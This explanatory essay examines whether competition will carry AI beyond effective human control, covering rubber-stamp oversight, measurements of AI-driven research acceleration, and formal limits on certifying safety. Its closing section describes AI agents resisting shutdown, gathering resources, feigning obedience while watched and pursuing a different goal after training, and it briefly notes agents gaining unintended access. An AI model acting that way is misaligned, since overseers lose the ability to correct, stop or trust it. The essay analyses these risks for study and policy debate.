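# Whether AI will outperform humans beyond the reach of human control, and how competition pushes that way

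## What does it mean for human control to become ineffective?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to decide what an AI system does, see what it is doing, correct it and stop it. Some researchers expect this control to fail as AI improves, and they largely blame competition, especially between firms that seek profit. In their view, whoever uses the most capable AI with the least delay gets ahead, so competitors tend to drop checks that take time. Others expect people to solve the problems as they arise, as people mostly have with earlier technologies, and to use AI itself for part of the work. Judging either view requires understanding how people could lose control of a system while still holding every formal power over it.

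Human control becomes ineffective when people keep formal authority over a system but no longer change what happens. Suppose an AI system at an insurance company settles 400 claims a day, and company rules require a manager to approve each one. Reading a file properly takes her fifteen minutes, so one day's claims would take a hundred hours. She could refuse to approve claims she hasn't read, but then payments would stall and customers would move to an insurer that pays faster. As far as anyone can tell, the system also makes fewer mistakes than her old staff did. So she approves all 400. She still has the authority to reject a claim, and the reject button works, but her approval no longer makes any difference to the outcome.

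The manager is invented, but there are real cases like hers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could detect AI systems slipping from human control, cites accounts from 2024 of officers in an active conflict who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They looked mainly for one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system classified people. Twenty seconds is the shortest time in those accounts, and it doesn't show how common the practice was. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. Even with more time and better training, the claims manager may still have no incentive to say no.

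### The four parts of control

Setting goals means deciding what a system is for and being able to change that decision later. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account on this, defining control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. People can keep the formal power to set goals while the system works towards something else. In one of the paper's examples, Air Canada's chatbot issued discounts that the airline's policy did not allow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more serious case in India, where a ration shop depended on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The state had a constitutional commitment to food, but the system did not follow it, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when the system denied someone a ration.

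Observing fails when nobody can read the records fast enough or understand them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Patients with this condition may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand up because they cannot sense what position their bodies are in. An operator who has a working off switch but no idea what the machine is doing has much the same problem.

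Correcting a system means changing what it does without shutting it down. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer can do this only with useful evidence, enough time to review it, permission to intervene, and a practical way to change the outcome. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes an overlapping list from earlier work, which also includes self-control and "fitting intentions", roughly the will to do the job attentively. Correcting an output does not necessarily correct the system that produced it. A claims manager can reject a claim, but if she cannot get the software changed, the same error will recur.

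Stopping, which seems the simplest of the four, can fail in two ways. People may not know in time that they should stop. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Or people may know they should stop but depend too heavily on the system to do so. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff can switch the system off at any time, but then it cannot pay any claims.

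People can keep control of an AI system without approving each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", through whom every decision passes, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in. By its definition an overseer belongs on the loop, and a person in the loop who only rubber-stamps decisions provides no meaningful oversight. It also reads Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, as requiring more than a person's presence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with human approval above some value or where vulnerable people are concerned, and monitoring for the rest. The claims manager could read the twenty largest claims in five hours and check a few of the others. That would be delegation, which means giving a task or decision to an AI system while keeping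 the power to take it back. Most organisations already work by delegation, and it becomes a problem only when that power doesn't really exist.

Ineffective control is also a weaker condition than what policymakers usually mean by "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and it notes that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. The claims manager's case doesn't meet that definition, because the company could recover within a year if it chose to. Chin and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, so that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, even when AI is far below superhuman level. They also insist on always asking who has control and at what level. For example, a company may keep control that its clerks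 or the public have lost.

### What it means to outperform people

An AI system outperforms people when it does a task better, faster, more cheaply or at larger scale than skilled people do. It often has some of these advantages without the others. A translation program may produce clumsier German than a good translator and still replace the translator for most work, because it costs next to nothing and finishes in seconds. A company can also run thousands of copies of a program at once, which it cannot do with its best employee.

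These advantages weaken human control in different ways. Speed leaves people less time to stop a process, and scale gives them too much to monitor. A low price makes human checks look expensive by comparison. Only higher quality undermines the reviewer's judgement, because a reviewer who disagrees with a better decision-maker is usually wrong. Wiener saw that the other advantages could do harm without it. Machines no more intelligent than people, he thought, could still outperform them at tasks and finish before anyone understood what the machines had done. So evidence that AI is fast and cheap is not evidence that it decides well.

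Three other terms recur in the dispute. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps to reach a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a company's databases. Agents make oversight harder because having a person approve each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. Ineffective control would matter much less if alignment were perfect, but people without effective control would have trouble finding out whether it was. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

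### The argument and the reply

The argument that competition will carry AI beyond human control has four premises:

1. AI will come to outperform people at most decisions that matter.
2. Superior performance makes human control costly or empty.
3. Competition punishes those who keep control anyway.
4. Precautions will not change this.

From these it follows that human control will become ineffective whatever precautions people take.

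The words "costly" and "empty" in premise 2 lead to different arguments. If control is merely costly, a firm without rivals could keep it anyway, so the conclusion depends on premise 3, which is about competitive pressure (the loss a firm or state expects if it is slower or more careful than its rivals). If control is empty because people can no longer tell good decisions from bad ones, even a single careful owner of all the world's AI would lose control, and competition only makes this happen sooner. People who worry about racing seem mostly concerned that control is costly, while people who worry about superintelligence seem mostly concerned that it is empty.

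Premise 4 is the most sweeping of the four, because a single precaution that worked, and that enough firms and states adopted, would make it false. A milder version, that the precautions people are likely to take in time will fall short, is easier to defend and still alarming. The argument also requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gave premise 1 a probability of 80%, and each later premise 80% assuming the earlier ones were true, would arrive at about 41% for all four. People sometimes state the conclusion with far more certainty than that, although control could also fail in some way that the argument leaves out.

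The reply from human ingenuity, put in the same form, has three premises:

- R1. People have generally found remedies for the problems that their technologies caused, as those problems arose.
- R2. The faults of AI will come to light early enough, and on a small enough scale, for people to repair them.
- R3. People can put AI itself to work on the remedies, so that their means of control grow along with the thing they have to control.

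These premises imply that human control will remain effective, or that people will restore it where it lapses. The argument depends heavily on R2. People can solve problems as they arise only if the problems can still be solved by then, and the Safety Report defines its scenarios as ones where this is extremely costly or impossible. A defender of the reply has to hold either that such cases will not occur or that milder failures will give enough warning.

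Defenders of the reply attack different premises. Some deny premise 1 and expect people to stay ahead in the judgements that matter. Wiener thought that for a long time there would always be "some level at which the brain is better", even if that level kept moving upwards. Others grant that AI will be better but deny premise 2 because, they say, people routinely direct things more capable than themselves. A third group denies premise 3, arguing that customers, staff and regulators may reward careful firms, in which case competition would favour control. Those who put their hope in better safeguards, in AI that checks AI, or in agreements to slow down deny premise 4. These positions are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

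### Losing control to better decision-makers

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart for the research group AI Impacts, makes a closely related argument in five steps ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). First, AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions. Second, most decisions will therefore probably go to AI wherever competence matters. Third, AI systems will also often be able to take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their better decision-making lets them manipulate situations. Fourth, if AI makes most decisions, people lose control of the future. Fifth, a future that people do not control will be bad by human values.

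*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) leaves out the step in which AI manipulates people, so its argument requires only that people keep choosing the better decision-maker. It compares the result to a child monarch, who holds official power but struggles to use it in his own interest because his advisers are so much more competent.

Neither version mentions competition. In both, decisions pass to AI because it is better at making them, so neither explains why a society that valued its own control above efficiency could not refuse to hand them over. Premise 3 is meant to answer that question. Grace and Young list competition and speed as separate arguments. Researchers also describe a related but slower and broader process called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

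The wiki page lists the counterargument that people do not generally seem to become disempowered by having software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. This challenges premise 2, and it seems right about existing software. For example, drivers still pick the destination when a navigation app finds better routes than they could. But users of such software still choose the goal and have some ability to tell whether the result was good, and premise 1 describes a world in which AI is better at most of that too. Past software therefore supports the counterargument only if people keep choosing the goals and judging the results.

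Grace and Young's second counterargument is against premise 3. They argue that companies are more competent than individuals but have not overpowered them, and that people could likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users. How well this works depends on whether users can tell a trustworthy system from one that only seems trustworthy. The wiki page quotes an analogy for this problem by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and must pick someone to run it from a crowd of applicants who can all behave well in an interview.

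### Early statements of the idea

Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863 as a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race", though he thought the machines would probably treat us kindly. He called for every machine to be destroyed, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. He added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

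In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that he expected machines to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in the novel never take control. In another remark that year, quoted by Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing accepted that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that the species would still feel "greatly humbled".

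Wiener emphasized speed more than intelligence. He warned that humans might act too slowly to keep effective control of machines, and he reported that checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that later writers relied on most. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

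## How far do AI systems already outperform people?

Premise 1 is that AI will come to outperform people at most decisions that matter. As of late 2026, AI systems work faster and more cheaply than skilled people on many tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer, and on some of these they also do better work. There is much less evidence for work where people disagree about what a good result would be, which includes many of the decisions that matter. Some of the most detailed measurements are of software and AI research, which matter more than most fields here because AI that is good at them can help build better AI.

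### The length of task that AI can complete

Researchers usually test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Scores are hard to compare across years, because models soon get nearly everything right and someone has to write a harder benchmark. To address this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, graded tasks by how long they take a skilled person in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR combined three collections of tasks, as Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One holds 66 fragments of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, while another, RE-Bench, holds problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then fitted a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the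 task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A five-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, if the task is like those METR uses, which are mostly in software. People often misread it as meaning that the model works on its own for five hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long.

A 50% success rate is a low standard. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2025, reached it on tasks that take a person about 4 hours and 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put the task length at 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If success rates follow the usual logistic curve, these two points imply that the model reaches 95% only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. That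 estimate is probably too low, since a few faulty tasks would pull the curve down at the short end. Still, a company deciding whether to let a model manage its accounts unsupervised would care far more about the 95% figure than the 50% one.

Horizons have still grown quickly, by roughly threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. This growth has made them hard to measure. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few that are long enough. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. METR now considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that level. So nobody can use the time horizon to tell how far ahead of Opus 4.5 the best models of late 2026 are.

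Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that no model scored above 30% on the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline. That figure is for models from early 2025, so it doesn't show what current models can do. METR also found a similar trend on the messier tasks alone. If that trend has continued, messiness delays AI without stopping it, though even the messier tasks were ones that METR could score.

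Other measures also show faster progress. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In an analysis of models up to late 2025, it found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate comparison of four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep, but several other curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

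### From more code to more finished work

METR has also tested how AI affects people's work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract, which Language Log reprinted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

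The tools in that trial are long out of date, and METR tried to repeat it with newer ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable, partly because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the gain. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but could no longer say by how much. The first trial still shows that self-reports can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

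People may also gain more speed than value. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of the difference comes from people using AI for things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a programmer might build six small tools in the time that one used to take, but need only two of them.

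The same difficulty affects the most striking figure from inside an AI company. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It added that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the real gain.

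Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and reading results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the simplest version of Kwa's model gives an overall speed-up of √(8 × 1), or about 2.8. His general formula is

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where U is the overall speed-up, β is the share of coding in the work, g is how much faster an hour of coding has become, and σ is how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of the other work. Nobody observes g directly, but the rise in code output, M, equals g^σ / U^(σ−1), and M is 8. With β at one half, U comes to about 2.7 if σ is 0.5 and about 2.9 if σ is 2, so the answer barely depends on σ. It depends much more on β. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the simple version would give 1.9. All of this also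 assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old. Kwa described the conclusion as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagree.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic. According to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware, it wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's products and systems, and Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled its speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and nobody outside the company has audited them. It published them days after filing to sell shares to the public, when it had an interest in looking impressive.

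Writing code is only part of research, which also involves deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI development tasks, a figure that thezvi cites in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. People still supervise that work. OpenAI, its main rival, has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

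The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

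The often-quoted figure of 1.9 is narrower. It compares growth since October 2025 with earlier growth on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It also depends on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure by adding newer unreleased models. The figure looks less solid in light of Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

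*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by 80,000 Hours, uses recent advances to illustrate how much AI would improve if two years of progress happened in one. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. Two years later, Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire office chat application. A year after that, AI had helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years.

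METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public must still rely on METR's judgement for the most important part of the finding.

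Anthropic's own estimates had been moving the same way. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It also admitted that its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought it plausible that the overall speedup did exceed a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

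That AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a meaningful amount now seems hard to deny. The doubling is a good deal less certain.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems. In a loose sense it has begun, but many writers reserve the term for AI that designs its successor with no human help, which hasn't happened. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

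Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Roughly, she reasons that AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace while total progress doubles, methods must improve three times as fast (half a unit from computing and one and a half from methods make two). Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, results grow only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range at this step is 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses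 up the easy ideas faster.

The results depend heavily on the overall speed-up used as the starting point. At 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same steps give 1.6 for methods and about 2.6 for labour. At 3, they give 5 and 25. The low figure is close to what Kwa's model gives, although he used data from the spring, before Anthropic had finished the newest models that METR counted.

Cotra points out that her figure of 10 is close to the gain of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October. That agreement shouldn't count for much, since METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, both because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the whole company's. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that similar polls had given a median of 2 for an earlier model in February and an average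 of 4 for Mythos Preview in the spring. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure in the spring nearer 1.6. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic found its AI as useful as having all its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour.

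Even if AI truly made research ten times faster, whether progress kept accelerating would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research. If it becomes more than twice as productive each time the total effort ever spent on research doubles, each doubling will take less time than the last. If it becomes less than twice as productive, each doubling will take longer, and progress will slow even though no human is holding it back. Scarce computers make acceleration less likely, since researchers who think ten times as fast still have to wait for their experiments.

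METR's figure of 1.9 fits either outcome, because it measures how fast progress is, not how the returns to research are changing. METR looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because new information had changed its view several times. Anthropic removed the analysis of these obstacles from the public version, so the evidence most relevant to a runaway loop is among the hardest for outsiders to assess.

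### Scores and power

A high test score is still some distance from power over what happens. In a test, someone hands the model a problem, gives it the tools it needs and decides in advance what counts as success. Outside a test, people have to do all of that too. An AI system might judge insurance claims better than any manager alive and still pay nobody until the insurer connects it to the bank account. Its score shows what it could do if people let it. (AI agents have sometimes got access that nobody meant to give them, as in several hacking incidents in 2026.)

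Real work also differs from tests in ways that matter more as tasks get longer. Understanding AI notes that long projects often involve other people, that their goals change along the way, and that people may not agree afterwards on how good the work was. Organisations have trouble judging their own staff on such projects, so it's not surprising that they lack good ways to judge AI. As a result, the abilities that researchers can measure may differ more and more from the ones people care about, and tests could miss both weaknesses and strengths in AI.

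What a model can do also depends on how much computing power is available to run it. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, estimated that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much with their own models as ordinary users have. Even if that is far too high, a company running thousands of copies at once can do things that a customer with the same model can't, although the model's score would be the same for both.

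AI's results in software and AI research strongly support premise 1 for tasks that people have already specified, but support it much less for deciding which tasks are worth doing. At Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code, people still set the research direction.

### When might AI surpass people?

Published forecasts depend heavily on what the forecaster is predicting. Cotra's is the most dramatic, an extrapolation she herself calls naive, which leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a more modest extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that he saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement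 by the end of 2028, as Futunn reported. Todd and Clark were predicting the automation of AI research, which could happen years before AI outperforms people at medicine or running a government, or only months before if the self-improvement loop is strong.

When recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly been too cautious. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a reason to take forecasts of shorter timelines seriously, though one year of surprises at one company is a small sample.

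People can accept nearly all of these measurements and still expect slower progress. Some of the recent gains came from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. A company can do that only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of its computing budget, after which gains should slow. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, so it may do much less for judgement, negotiation or choosing what to work on. Someone who believes these skills are the hard ones for AI to learn could expect people to keep an advantage for decades, even if METR's estimate is correct.

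Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has a more basic objection. He argues that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, don't acquire the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan, and that more training of the same kind won't supply it. Progress in software and mathematics makes this harder to believe as a general limit on reasoning, because both require long chains of steps, but it remains plausible for physical work. LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually through a different design, so he disputes the shorter forecasts and the method behind them more than premise 1.

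## Why would better performance weaken human control?

A machine can be good at a task and still be easy to control, just as a fast calculator is as easy to switch off as a slow one. Premise 2, that superior performance makes human control a disadvantage or a formality, therefore needs a mechanism, and its defenders have proposed four. AI may make decisions too fast for anyone to review, or too complex for anyone to understand. It may work against people who try to correct it. Or it may do what people want while they come to depend on it so heavily that taking decisions back would do too much harm. Only resistance to correction requires AI whose aims conflict with its users', so better alignment alone would not remove the problems of speed, complexity and dependence.

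### Too fast to review

Like the claims manager, a reviewer can't read every decision when AI makes hundreds a day. Her employer can hold each decision until she has read it, which loses AI's speed, or hire more reviewers, which loses the savings. Otherwise she can only check a sample.

Sampling works well for errors that can be corrected later. Suppose the claims manager checks a random 20 of the 400 claims that the AI system settles each day, and the system gets 1% of them wrong. She has an 18% chance of finding a mistake on any given day and a 63% chance over a five-day week. By the end of that week the system has made about 20 mistakes, but the insurer can reopen those claims and pay people what it owes them. Speed is most dangerous where a single error does harm that nobody can undo. For example, if one mistake could black out a city, finding it in Friday's sample would be too late to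 prevent the harm.

Chin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which can't keep a room comfortable however powerful the heating is. But people don't have to intervene as often as the system acts. In another of their examples, a delivery company gets its parcels delivered on time by setting constraints and offering bonuses, without steering its drivers' trucks. People can constrain AI in a similar way, for example by capping how much a trading program may lose in a day and having a second program enforce the cap at the same speed. This works as long as people can say in advance what the system must not do, which is harder when its work is complicated.

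### Too complex to understand

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on how much anyone can control a complicated situation. He derived this limit, the law of requisite variety, from a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, who represents disturbances, picks a row. The other player, the controller, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the two meet is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a controller who always picks the same column gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

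Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of disturbance and 10 possible responses. Any one outcome appears at most once in each column, so at most 10 disturbances can lead to it. Sorting 1,000 disturbances into groups of 10 takes 100 groups. Even a perfect controller therefore leaves at least 100 kinds of outcome, and to get down to one she would need 1,000 different responses. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law is

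V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The worry with AI is that a capable system can act in far more ways than its overseer can respond. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has two responses, so under Ashby's assumption she could at best cut the 1,000 kinds of outcome to 500.

The usual objection is that a controller only needs to control the outcomes that matter. Ashby himself held that living things survive if a few essential variables, such as blood volume, stay within an acceptable range. If 10 responses to 1,000 disturbances leave 100 possible outcomes, and all 100 are acceptable, the controller needs no more responses. Ashby also assumed that, for any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, but often many disturbances lead to the same one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only move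 more or less randomly, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a quite complex environment. If, for each response, every outcome results from 100 different disturbances, 10 responses can be enough to reduce 1,000 disturbances to a single outcome. An off switch is the extreme case, because it produces the same outcome whatever the machine was doing.

This objection succeeds against the claim that complexity alone defeats control. But an off switch helps only where "off" is an acceptable outcome, and in a hospital that runs on the system it may not be. The controller must also know what she is responding to. Ashby gave a more general version of the law in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

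H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

Here E is the outcome, D the disturbance and R the response, and H_D(R) is how unpredictable the response remains to someone who knows the disturbance. A controller who always matches her response to the disturbance has an H_D(R) of zero and gets the full benefit of her ten responses. If she picks among them at random, H_D(R) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and she does no better than someone with a single response. A reviewer who can't follow an AI system's reasoning is close to picking at random, so giving her more ways to intervene won't help her.

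### Can anyone certify a program as safe?

People wouldn't need to follow each decision if they could prove, before switching a system on, that it would never do serious harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper they published in its final form in 2021, argued that no general procedure can do this. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that correctly answers for any program and any input whether running the program would harm people.
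2. Take any harmless program T with an input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. So applying Harm to the new program would reveal whether T finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program and input. Harm therefore cannot exist.

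The proof is valid, but it has less to do with superior performance than the paper's title suggests, because it also applies to very simple programs. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 machines with only five working states each. Mathematicians believed all of them would run for ever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case by proving what these machines would do, although no procedure can do this for every machine.

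Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, base their reply on that difference. They propose building only programs that people can certify, by joining parts with proven properties in ways that preserve the proof. In one design, a checker examines every output of an AI model and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default. As long as the model always finishes, the system can never give an output the checker would reject.

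Writing the checker is the hard part. A program can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but to check that a business plan will harm nobody, it needs a definition of harm and a forecast of the plan's effects. Melo and colleagues also admit that running a model in a loop, as an AI agent does, can break the guarantee. They propose forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. People could then check its behaviour in principle, but perhaps not in practice, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

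Another reason Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs is that they expect people to want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and poverty, which need general programs that take in the state of the whole world. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds that a certificate may no longer hold after a system modifies itself, and that no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will. He argues that using a more capable AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor would need a certificate too. These results again concern all possible systems. A developer could refuse any modification without its own proof, but would then have to refuse almost all of them, because nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do.

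The mathematics therefore rules out a universal guarantee, but people also lack one when they approve medicines or hire staff, and they rely on good evidence instead. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that billions of programs already run without formal proof of safety. Superior performance becomes a special problem if AI can make the evidence misleading.

### When AI works against correction

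An AI agent picks actions that make it more likely to achieve its goal. Shutting it down or changing its goal would usually reduce the chance of achieving the original one. Staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding interference would therefore help with a wide range of goals, including harmless ones. If the agent can also predict how people will react, it may find that appearing obedient works better than resisting openly, at least while they can still stop it. Greater ability makes all of this easier, because a better planner is more likely to recognise a test or find a gap in its restrictions.

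This argument shows why resistance could happen, but not that it must. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a system's objective and constraints determine whether resources and continued operation are useful to it. A program that answers one question and then stops has little use for either. Melo and colleagues suggest giving a system that runs past a deadline a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. That would remove the incentive to keep running if training produced a system that worked towards the stated rewards. They acknowledge that a large model might pursue the intended goal in training and a different one afterwards.

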